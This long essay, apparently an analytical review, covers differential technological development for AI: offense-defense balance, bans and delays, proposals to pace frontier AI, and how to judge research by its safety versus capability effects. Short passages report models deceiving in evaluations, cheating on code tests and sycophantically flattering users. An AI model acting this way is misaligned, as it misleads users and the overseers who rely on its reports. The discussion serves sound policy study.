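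It may be impossible to classify AI as a whole as protective or not. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out that pattern-recognition software can detect an intrusion or help to design one that escapes detection, and that a system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. But they think attackers often start with an advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. In their account, the balance also depends on who can use a system, how easily users can modify it and which safeguards surround it. A developer can therefore change the balance by changing how it releases a model, even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

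Even a clear shift towards defence may not make people better off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that decide how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because deterrence then takes little spending. When attackers have a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. States do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that break out are large. A new defence could therefore leave two states worse off if it moves them from a large attacker's advantage into this middle range. The model covers states that survive their wars, so it applies less to weapons that could end civilisation even in a short war.

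### Whether technology has shifted the balance before

If past inventions rarely changed the balance between attack and defence, we would have less reason to worry about future ones. Historically, that balance looks fairly stable. War deaths per head show no clear long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, although armies went from swords to nuclear missiles in that time. Computing has become roughly ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet neither hackers nor defenders have won a decisive advantage. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks.

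A possible explanation is that attackers need defences too. An invading army has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own machines, so a technology that favours attack both helps and endangers the people who use it.

*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* accepts that the lack of a trend in conflict deaths hints at an interesting form of stability, but objects that these deaths do not measure the balance between offence and defence. They also depend on how often states choose to fight, how large their armies are and how well doctors treat the wounded. The balance has shifted without leaving a lasting trend in the death rate. Castles favoured defenders until cannon could break the walls, and machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again in the First World War.

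The explanation for stability also fails for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible with a pathogen and doesn't expect to survive, because that person has no use for a defence. History is therefore somewhat reassuring about conflict between states, but much less so about the small groups that Nielsen worries about. Decades of experience with nuclear weapons in a few countries are also little guide to what would happen with a weapon that thousands of people could make.

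*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance of their own, and that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. But it treats AI and especially biotechnology as partial exceptions, and considers some defensive acceleration in those fields very promising if done carefully and at sufficient scale.

### Acting on imperfect judgements

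Nielsen thinks it is often reasonably clear whether an existing technology raises or lowers risk. Flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft, for example, clearly lower it. He finds it harder to judge the long-run effects of the new technologies that differential technological development is supposed to guide. He recommends that people regularly reconsider whether a line of work still counts as protective and seek independent opinions from varied sources. He also suggests studying which past technologies had surprising consequences, and perhaps using prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

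A simple calculation shows how accurate such judgements have to be. Suppose half of all proposed projects are protective and half are dangerous, and a funder classifies each one correctly with probability p. A protective project does one unit of good, and a dangerous project does k units of harm. Funding everything that looks protective helps on average if

p > k/(1 + k).

The funder only needs to be right more than half the time when a dangerous project does as much harm as a protective one does good (k = 1), but more than 75% of the time when it does three times as much harm.

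A funder that can revise its judgements doesn't need to be as accurate at the start. If it discovers half of its mistakes early enough to prevent the harm, k falls from 3 to 1.5 and the required accuracy falls to 60%. But cancelling a project achieves little once its results are public, so revision helps more with a device that a company still controls than with a published recipe. A funder that can't reach the required accuracy on every proposal can restrict itself to the clear cases. The premise that people can recognise protective technologies holds for those cases, but weakens the further ahead they try to look.

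### Ways to speed up or delay a technology

Governments and private donors can speed up a protective technology by funding it. Entrepreneur First, a British start-up investor, has built a programme around "def/acc", its version of Buterin's idea. The difference the programme makes depends on whether its companies would have found other investors anyway. Governments can also promise to buy a vaccine or an air filter before it exists, which reduces the risk to the company that develops it.

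Other measures work mainly by delay. Liability, for example, gives companies a reason to postpone a product until it is safer, because they must pay for the harm they cause. That incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay, and it disappears when the harm would leave nobody alive to sue.

Publication norms can slow the spread of dangerous knowledge. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a system in which a journal would verify a result, announce that it exists without giving details, and record who found it first so the researcher could claim credit later. The physicist Leo Szilárd and his colleagues arranged something similar in the 1940s to keep nuclear research from helping Germany.

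A ban forbids an activity, while a pause stops it until a set date or until a condition is met. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work. They then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

### What past delays achieved

The ban on ozone-destroying chemicals worked even though some producers cheated. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out CFCs, which had once seemed a safe replacement for ammonia. The damage depends on the total amount released, so if 99% of producers of equal size comply, the ban prevents about 99% of the harm. With a pathogen that could spread around the world by itself, a single violation of a ban could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 100 laboratories each had an independent 1% chance of breaking the ban, there would be about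 a 63% chance that at least one did.

Nielsen finds it plausible that opponents of nuclear power, without an outright ban, stopped or considerably delayed certain types of nuclear technology by making them so expensive to develop that nobody did. One might object that those technologies had no great commercial potential and so don't contradict Bostrom's premise about bans. Nielsen answers that commercial potential itself depends on public opinion and other outside conditions. He leaves open whether the delay was good for humanity. Nuclear plants could have replaced coal, so the opposition may have held back a substitute technology.

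Export limits on chip-making machines show that governments can restrict access to a technology when one company controls an essential step in making it. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing circuits on chips. In 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he guesses that catching up might take well over a decade. This fits Sandberg's finding that bans work best where the infrastructure is large, costly and visible.

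But a long delay in making chips has not produced an equally long delay in AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories, though short of chips, are only six or seven months behind American ones. They can smuggle chips, learn from American models and copy methods that have already proved efficient. So a government that delays one component should expect a shorter delay in whatever people build with it.

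Restrictions sometimes delay the protective technology. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. In the previous section's timing model, such a ban moves P later and leaves D unchanged.

Nielsen sees signs of a much broader slowdown. Economic growth has been weaker worldwide since about 1970, and he suggests that part of the reason may be the rise of regulators and norms that make new technologies harder to introduce. The economist Robert Gordon's explanation is that the most important inventions, such as refrigeration and the aeroplane, can only be made once. If Nielsen is right, societies have shown that they can slow technology for decades, though not that they can choose which technologies to slow.

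### Whether people can slow AI

Technological determinism is the view that human choices can hardly alter the path of technology. Grace replies that people pursue only a tiny fraction of the technologies they could build, and that they have drastically slowed several valuable ones out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking and the genetic modification of food. Countries have also held back from altering the genes of human embryos, even though they have no explicit agreement and such alterations might have made them more competitive. When a scientist in China altered embryos anyway, the authorities imprisoned him.

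Valuable inventions can also be delayed for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was then a leading cause of death. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people commonly assume.

Her examples refute the strongest form of determinism. They do not contradict Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because that conjecture sets no date. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat a temporary delay as no delay at all. In the timing model, a six-year delay more than halved the risk, provided protective work continued.

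The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect, because few of these technologies were expected to bring their owners so much profit and military power at once. Grace argues that if an AI system would probably destroy its makers along with everyone else, they have no incentive to build it. That would deter them only if they believed the danger was real, and she acknowledges that they may be mistaken about it, or may value scientific success more than a risk some years away.

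Grace also collects arguments against slowing AI. The writer Scott Alexander feared that activists would mostly slow the United States and the most careful companies, leaving the lead to reckless ones. Others believe that safety research is most productive just before dangerous systems arrive, so an early delay would gain little. Another worry is that if developers stop training larger models while computing power continues to grow, they may make a sudden leap when they resume, which is harder for society to prepare for than steady progress. Limiting computing power itself would reduce that problem.

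Grace thinks coordination may not require a world government. Almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, though many people find them beautiful, because it would seem odd. Norms among researchers could work in a similar way. This is her most speculative argument as applied to AI, since a single company can gain a great deal from breaking such a norm. She has no strong view on whether people should try to slow any particular research, but thinks the first guess should be "probably" and that the idea deserves serious thought.

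### Pacing the frontier

The debate moved into the AI industry in July 2026, when employees of leading companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". By August, development at the frontier seemed to have slowed, partly because companies had paused some work after safety incidents. The columnist M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, although the companies had not formally agreed to slow down. The White House planned to vet the most advanced models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test such models across the industry, and other AI leaders had endorsed the proposal.

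In September the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the growth of capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". This applies both halves of Bostrom's rule to AI, though Amodei's company earns its money by building more capable models.

Amodei worried that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits, and that governments seek global coordination, particularly with China. He favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Once a model reached a certain level of capability, its developer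 would have to show evidence of specific safety properties before taking it further. He said slowing down would be worthwhile only if companies used the time to improve their security, alignment research, tests and understanding of what happens inside models. The timing model supports this condition.

The Associated Press reported that President Donald Trump resisted the idea and vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI. The plan to vet models suggests his administration was more willing to check finished products than to limit the pace of research.

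Some supporters of rapid progress welcomed a slower pace. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up his position as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) argued in October that most companies could gain much from the AI they already had. It cited surveys in which 88% of organisations used AI for at least one business function, but the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, remained below 10% in almost every function. If so, a delay would do ordinary businesses little harm. It could harm patients more, since Amodei himself expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

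At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done on its own. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the company had postponed the initial training of its next leading model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capability work to alignment and security. It had also begun waiting 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the next one. Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could develop its own successor without human involvement.

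These steps show that a company can change its own timing, but they have little direct effect on the world's timing. With the previous section's hypothetical hazard of 2% a year and gap of ten years, a six-week delay lowers the total risk by only about 0.2 percentage points, even if every developer observes it. The staff transfer could matter more if it brings protection forward by months.

Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and resume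 it, slowly, only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that people can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism without arguing for it.

How much the United States could slow down alone depends on how China would respond. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese laboratories would slow down too, rather than overtake as many people assume, because they benefit from following American work, much as a cyclist close behind the leader faces less wind. It estimates that without this work to follow, they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back new models for six months, their rivals would have nothing new to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.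 Limiting the computing power that American companies use for research would shrink their lead but probably not end it, according to ChinaTalk. Both this estimate and Lifland's argument could be right, since a lead of about a year leaves room for a modest slowdown without an agreement, but not for one that lasts many years.

Protective measures also advanced during these months. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* that by late November the United States had a national policy for nucleic acid screening, the checking of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. In early December, *AI #197* reported that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators, as Amodei had urged. These measures do not depend on an agreement with China, and they are useful whether or not capability research slows down.

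Any agreement to slow AI development would need a measure of speed, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Under his proposal, as described in Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), leading laboratories would promise not to pass a set score until they could monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not name a first threshold, and nobody has signed a binding agreement. He conceded that perplexity does not directly track performance on the tasks people care about. Better reasoning techniques can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so a company could keep advancing without breaking the limit.

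In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Thomas Larsen and Dean (2026) instead propose limiting an input, the computing power used for capability research. AI companies would disclose how they use their computing power, an independent auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would then move computing power away from capability research. In one example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its computing power, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51% and other research, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

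Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a formula in which each halving of the research share delays a milestone by at most the time research inputs take to double. Going from 64% to 15% is about two halvings, so a full year's delay is possible only if research inputs take at least about six months to double. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to arrange something more durable.

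Such a cap would require the auditor to decide which research increases capability. Training a larger model clearly does. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research, but it also makes the model more useful to everyone who gives it instructions.

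## Judging AI research by its effects on safety and on capability

Individual researchers, like the auditor, have to decide which research increases capability. Before starting or publishing a project, many people who work on AI safety ask whether it would advance safety more than capability. This test applies Bostrom's rule about technologies to a single piece of research.

### From deadlines to a test

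Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, gave the reasoning behind the test in *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* in 2012. He thought humanity's task was to build or become a superintelligence that shares human values, and that this would be very difficult. He therefore considered progress harmful if it brought the deadline for this task closer without helping to complete it. Dai disliked the phrase "AI risk" because it suggests a small chance of sudden disaster. Researchers whose programs could never destroy the Earth might conclude that their work was harmless, even though it reduced the time left to solve the problem.

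In the timing model, the projects Dai described make the danger arrive sooner but not the protection. Most safety research is less clear-cut because it may make both arrive sooner. In that case, it shortens the dangerous gap only if it brings the protection forward by more time than it does the danger.

One reader of Dai's post asked whether statistics, speech recognition and self-driving cars counted as AI progress. Dai conceded that he saw no natural place to draw the line and that his argument could extend to computer hardware. Another reader pointed out that the field rewards impressive demonstrations, so researchers who avoid them tend to end up in less prestigious jobs, with less influence over the best students. Dai had made a similar sacrifice by turning down offers to co-author academic papers on his decision theory, though he expected at most to slow AI down a little.

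### Measuring a differential improvement

Ten years later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, tried to make the test measurable. They observe that greater capability has mixed effects on safety, since a more capable model avoids some failures but can do more damage if it has harmful goals or if someone misuses it. A method that improves a safety score by making the model generally more capable may therefore leave the total risk unchanged, or even raise it. They use the term "capability externality" for an advance in capability that safety research causes as a side effect.

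Such externalities are common because safety research and capability research overlap. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general data, makes models more accurate and more reliable on unusual inputs. Research on truthfulness also overlaps with capability research. A truthful model needs accurate beliefs, confidence that matches how often it is right, and honesty, which means asserting only what it believes. More accurate beliefs make a model more capable at almost everything, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear gain in safety to work on confidence and honesty instead.

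They ask researchers to measure a method's effect on a specific safety goal, such as resisting inputs designed to fool the model. They also ask them to measure its effect on proxies for general capability, such as accuracy in classifying photographs or scores in Atari video games. If safety improves relative to capability, the researchers can claim a differential improvement. More cautious researchers would look for methods that leave capability almost unchanged.

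Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which flags new kinds of input or behaviour. They plotted how well models detected anomalies against their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones tended to detect anomalies better, but some methods improved detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

Here is an example of how to read such a plot, using invented numbers. Researchers often score a detector by the probability that it rates a random anomaly as more anomalous than a random normal case, so 50% is chance. Suppose an ordinary model with 76% accuracy has a detection score of 80%, and that ordinary models gain one point of detection for every two points of accuracy. A new model with 80% accuracy and a detection score of 82% is exactly on the trend. It is better at detecting anomalies, but only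 by as much as its higher accuracy predicts, so it isn't a differential improvement. A method that raises detection to 86% while accuracy stays at 76% is six points above the trend, so it would count as a differential improvement.

Hendrycks and Mazeika anticipate the objection that studying the dangers of advanced systems requires advancing capability. One of Dai's readers had raised it in 2012, doubting that anyone could have designed secure online banking before the internet. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to develop any they need later. They also reject the argument that a well-meaning laboratory should race ahead of its rivals. They consider it highly dubious that the laboratory could keep the large lead over the whole field that this would require, and they add that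 spending the same resources on safety might reduce risk more.

### Side effects outside the laboratory

A benchmark measures what a method does to a model, but much of the method's effect on the pace of AI comes from what companies do next. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe several such effects in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A better-behaved model is more useful, so it earns more money for training the next one, and it may also help with the research. Ideas from safety research can also spread to work on capability. Researchers who extended the length of text that a model can handle wrote that they could not have done so without inspiration from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Even warnings can speed up AI, since concern about its dangers was part of the reason people founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

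Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to favour work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much more useful it makes AI systems. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness, so a government or charity that pays for it may only replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

Alignment research can backfire even if it adds nothing to capability. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a company would earn $1 billion by deploying a model, and an accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $2 billion. If the chance of an accident is 60%, the company expects to lose $1.2 billion from accidents, so it doesn't deploy the model. If alignment work then halves the chance to 30%, the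 company's expected loss falls to $0.6 billion and it deploys the model, which exposes society as a whole to an expected $3 billion of harm.

This is a case of the risk compensation discussed earlier, and the two measurements would not detect it. Guest and colleagues propose licences so that a regulator could block a deployment whose risks society would not accept.

### Research that more people cannot shorten

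A project can also pass the test and still do harm by producing the wrong kind of safety research. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided into five-year pieces that people can work on at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year pieces. Four researchers could work on these at the same time, but adding more people would not finish any piece sooner, because each step depends on the one before.

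If AGI is 26 years away and the four researchers begin now, they finish a year before it arrives. Suppose another project completes 200 person-years of the parallel work and, as a side effect, does 100 person-years of capability research, which is two units of safety for every unit of capability. If the field would otherwise have taken two years to do that much capability research, AGI arrives after 24 years instead of 26. By then people have completed all the parallel work and 96 of the 100 person-years of serial work. The work on alignment is 99.6% complete when AGI arrives, but finishing it would take another year.

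In Soares's own version, the trade looks even better because the project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work in exchange for the two lost years, but it is still fatal. To make up for the lost time, a project would have to shorten all four serial pieces by at least a year each, and shortening only three would achieve nothing.

The example is stark because everyone knows the deadline. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now. The serial work then has a 62.5% chance of being finished in time, and losing two years lowers that to 57.5%. A project with large enough benefits elsewhere could justify the loss of five percentage points.

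Soares's example assumes that alignment contains long stretches of serial research. He points to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, where somebody had to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. He thinks observing the behaviour of existing models is mostly parallel work, while developing a theory of how minds pursue goals is more serial. He is therefore more positive about some theoretical research, even though it might advance capability. If people can align AI mainly by testing models and fixing what they find, his example is much weaker.

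A second reply starts from the view, mentioned in the previous section, that safety research is most productive just before dangerous systems arrive. Progress now may also use up easy improvements and slow later progress. A participant in one forum debate suggested that speeding up AI by a year today might bring the final date forward by only half a year. The world would then lose a year now and regain half a year later, which would break even if later years are worth twice as much. Soares doubts that a rush of talent near the end could replace slow conceptual work. But if the loss in his example were also halved, the two lost years would become one, and the four researchers would finish just in time.

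### What would have happened anyway

Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir makes the opposite objection, that the test exaggerates the harm of advancing capability. Many people are trying to make AI more capable, so somebody else would have made most of those advances anyway. Far fewer people work on safety, so a result that one of them misses may not appear for years. He therefore argues for judging a project by its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with what would have happened without it.

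Suppose a project advances capability by 30 units and safety by 10, so it fails the ratio test badly. If others would soon have achieved 95% of the capability advance but only 20% of the safety advance, the project's counterfactual effects are 1.5 units of capability and 8 of safety, and it passes the test with a safety-to-capability ratio of more than five to one.

Sudhir also worries that the test rewards harmless but useless work, since a project that does almost nothing for safety and nothing for capability has an excellent ratio. He expects a serious solution to alignment to require some risky thinking about more powerful designs. A researcher who replied to him said he had plans for aligning particular kinds of AGI but could not explain them without describing those designs. The researcher therefore discussed the plans only in private with a handful of people, which left few others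 able to find flaws in them.

The relative numbers of safety and capability researchers give Sudhir's argument some support. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from an earlier stage of the field, estimated that there were about 300 researchers working on machine learning or AI for every one working on AGI safety. Guest and colleagues think that with proportions like these, accidental contributions to capability may be small at the margin.

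But a headcount is a poor measure of the influence of a few important people, and discoveries that would have been made anyway would usually have been made later. If a rival would have made the same discovery in six months, publishing it now can still bring dangerous systems forward by up to six months. Soares adds that this excuse is weakest for unusual research, which seldom shortens the time to AGI but could shorten it a great deal when it does, because nobody else was about to have the idea. Also, if each of twenty laboratories excuses itself because the other nineteen would have done the same, none of them takes responsibility for the speed they jointly create.

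### A ratio without common units

Even with a correct estimate of counterfactual effects, it is unclear what "more safety than capability" means, because the comparison depends on the scales used. A project might raise a safety score by 6 points and a capability score by 3, for a ratio of two to one. If the capability scale ran to 1,000 instead of 100, the same project would raise capability by 30 points, and the ratio would be one to five. Sudhir notes that there is no principled reason to require a ratio above one.

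Stretching a scale evenly at least preserves the ranking of projects. Other changes can reverse it. Suppose two methods each add 3 points of capability, and that method A raises a system's reliability from 90% to 99% while method B raises another's from 50% to 65%. In percentage points B looks better, with a gain of 15 against 9. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend counting "nines" of reliability, however, with the formula

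k = −log₁₀(1 − p),

where p is the probability of success. This gives 90% one nine and 99% two. On that scale, method A gains 1 and method B about 0.15, so A looks more than six times as good.

One remedy is to convert both effects into risk. A project then reduces the total if

(gain in safety ÷ gain in capability) > (risk added per unit of capability ÷ risk removed per unit of safety).

If each point of capability adds 0.3 percentage points of risk and each point of safety removes 0.1, a project must add more than three points of safety per point of capability to reduce risk. Rescaling either measure changes the project's ratio and the required ratio by the same factor, so the verdict stays the same. Time can also serve as the common unit. With the timing model's hypothetical hazard of 2% a year and gap of ten years, a project that brings protection forward by three months and danger by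 one month lowers the risk by about 0.27 percentage points. But converting to a common unit replaces a laboratory measurement with a forecast of danger, and people disagree far more about the forecast.

The more cautious version of Hendrycks and Mazeika's test avoids this difficulty, because a method that improves safety and leaves capability unchanged does so on every scale. Their plot of anomaly detection also avoids it, because rescaling the axes moves the trend line too, and a model above the line stays above it. The difficulty arises only for projects that advance both safety and capability, which include many of the methods that companies use.

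### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developer then trains the original model to give answers that the second one rates highly. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that because users prefer smarter models, training a model to please them when it summarises text, answers questions and writes code can make it more capable in general. They suggested teaching models more lasting human values instead of preferences about tasks.

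Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. His main argument was that researchers need to build a basic solution before they can study how it fails. In his view, an objection to RLHF is unpersuasive if nobody has tried the method and seen the problem. More ambitious methods, including one in which AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, use the same ingredients. He agreed that improving RLHF is not automatically good and that researchers should explain which important failure their work addresses.

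He thought the harm was small, because companies could get nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and they would have adopted RLHF once they needed it. His "wild" guess was that all his work at OpenAI on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have hidden how capable the models already were, so that progress would have come more abruptly when people found out.

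In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. By his estimate, ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and advanced capability as much as $10 billion of investment would have. Christiano thought the convenient chat format, easy access and stronger underlying models explained more of ChatGPT's success than RLHF did.

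Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreement once they compared numbers. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. Christiano then estimated that the ChatGPT release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. In the timing model, bringing the danger forward by one week adds about 0.03 percentage points of risk, while 16 weeks adds about 0.5. Even at Habryka's highest figure, the work on RLHF could still have been a net benefit if it had brought adequate protection forward by more than four months, but nobody in the exchange estimated how far it had done so.

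The evidence on what RLHF contributed was poor. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5 on answers that reviewers rated highly and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them, but OpenAI might have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to "Sydney", the Bing chatbot, which some observers believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. He considered it commercially unviable because it behaved so badly. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since earlier models without RLHF repeated themselves less than Sydney did.

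Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capability. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way makes a difference, and that harmful side effects must be weighed against benefits. He was right to reject the argument, which would dismiss or condemn almost any research with a side effect. But the argument is a useful warning against discounting the capability advance as inevitable while claiming full credit for the safety advance that came with it.

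By 2026, both sides could cite evidence from later models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. One would expect this sort of failure from training a model to win approval. *RLHS* (2026) proposes a remedy for a related flaw. A customer may rate a shopping assistant highly and regret it when the television arrives without the promised feature, so the researchers showed evaluators simulated consequences before asking for their ratings. In tests on shopping, restaurant and course advice, this improved alignment compared with ordinary RLHF. The work is an example of people learning from the failures of a working method, as Christiano had predicted they would.

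Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI in 2021, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that alignment, though unsolved, looks increasingly solvable. It had been unclear whether companies could keep language models aligned while greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and early results were worrying. OpenAI's o1 often deceived in evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on tests of its code. OpenAI has since reported that its models' scores on a set of beneficial traits rose substantially between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026, though the company was grading its own models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also finds that newer models are better aligned, but not by enough to keep up with the higher stakes that come with their capabilities.

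*What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers did much to advance capability over the past decade and helped the three leading AGI companies push ahead in the name of safety. On this view, the distinction between alignment and capability research has lost most of its meaning. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* warns that people are repeating the mistake by building automated alignment researchers, which closely resemble systems for automating AI research in general.

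If Leike's optimism proves justified, Christiano will have been right that simple feedback methods lead to better ones. That still wouldn't settle whether the work was worth the acceleration in AI development, because nobody can observe how quickly AI and its safeguards would have developed without the work.

### A safety tax that rises and falls

A safety method also has to reach the people who build dangerous systems. A commenter on Soares's post objected that no one can give alignment to every AI like a vaccine, since other companies and countries would have to choose to use it. They are more likely to do so if the safety tax is low, meaning that building a system safely adds little cost and sacrifices little performance.

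Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who studies long-term risks, argues that the necessary tax changes as AI becomes more capable. He expects it to be low for early AGI, because systems about as smart as people have few ways to threaten humanity's survival, and highest for mildly to moderately superintelligent systems. He expects it to fall again by the time of strong superintelligence, because he thinks people will then have much better theory and plenty of practice.

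The table gives invented figures, with the tax as a share of all spending on development.

| Stage | Tax needed | Tax that developers will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Early AGI | 10% | 30% |
| Mild to moderate superintelligence | 33% | 30% |
| Strong superintelligence | 15% | 30% |

Developers are safe at the beginning and at the end but not in the middle. A project that cuts the tax on early AGI by eight points saves them money without making the dangerous middle stage safer. A project that cuts the tax in the middle stage by four points brings it down to 29%, which developers will pay. An agreement that made them willing to pay 35% would work too. A ratio that adds up safety gains regardless of when they matter would wrongly favour the first project.

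AI can also change its own safety tax by automating research. Suppose safety needs a third of the spending, or one dollar for every two spent on capability. If AI then doubles the productivity of capability research but not of safety research, developers must spend half of the money on safety to keep the same balance of progress. If AI doubles the productivity of safety research instead, they need to spend only a fifth.

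Cotton-Barratt suspects that companies will automate capability research first, because it has clearer measures of success, while good safety research may need a kind of philosophical judgement that is harder to automate. He wants people to speed up the uses of AI that would help them through the dangerous period, and to prepare politically to coordinate on a high tax. He isn't very confident about when the tax will peak. One reader gave superintelligence only a 30% to 40% chance of having sound philosophical judgement by default, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted. If the reader is right, the tax could stay high for much longer.

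### Safety progress, restraint and evaluation

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides the problem differently. An AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most capable system it has built or deployed, and a safety range, which is the most capable system it could deploy safely. The developer is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range. Three factors help keep it there: safety progress, which extends the range; capability restraint, which holds back the frontier; and risk evaluation, which the developer uses to determine where both are.

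The ratio test cannot measure the value of risk evaluation. Suppose a company has a model at level 7 on some capability scale and believes it can safely deploy anything up to level 8, when the true limit is 6.5. A better evaluation reveals the mistake, and the company does not deploy the model. The evaluation may have prevented a disaster, but its ratio is zero divided by zero because it made no system safer or more capable.

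The scheme also shows why the ratio test can mislead when a developer is already close to its limit. If the frontier is at 5 and the safety range extends to 8, a project that raises each by one level leaves the margin unchanged. If the frontier is at 9 and the range still ends at 8, the company is already one level over its limit. A project that extends the range by two levels and the frontier by one passes the test by two to one and brings both to 10. The company is then no longer over its limit, but it has no margin if it has overestimated its safety range even slightly.

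Carlsmith's scheme has to cover many developers, each with its own capability frontier and safety range. A careful company can stay within its safety range while a less careful one exceeds its own. Publishing a safety method may extend both companies' ranges. Publishing a capability advance may push both frontiers forward, so a project that is safe for the company running it can still endanger everyone else.

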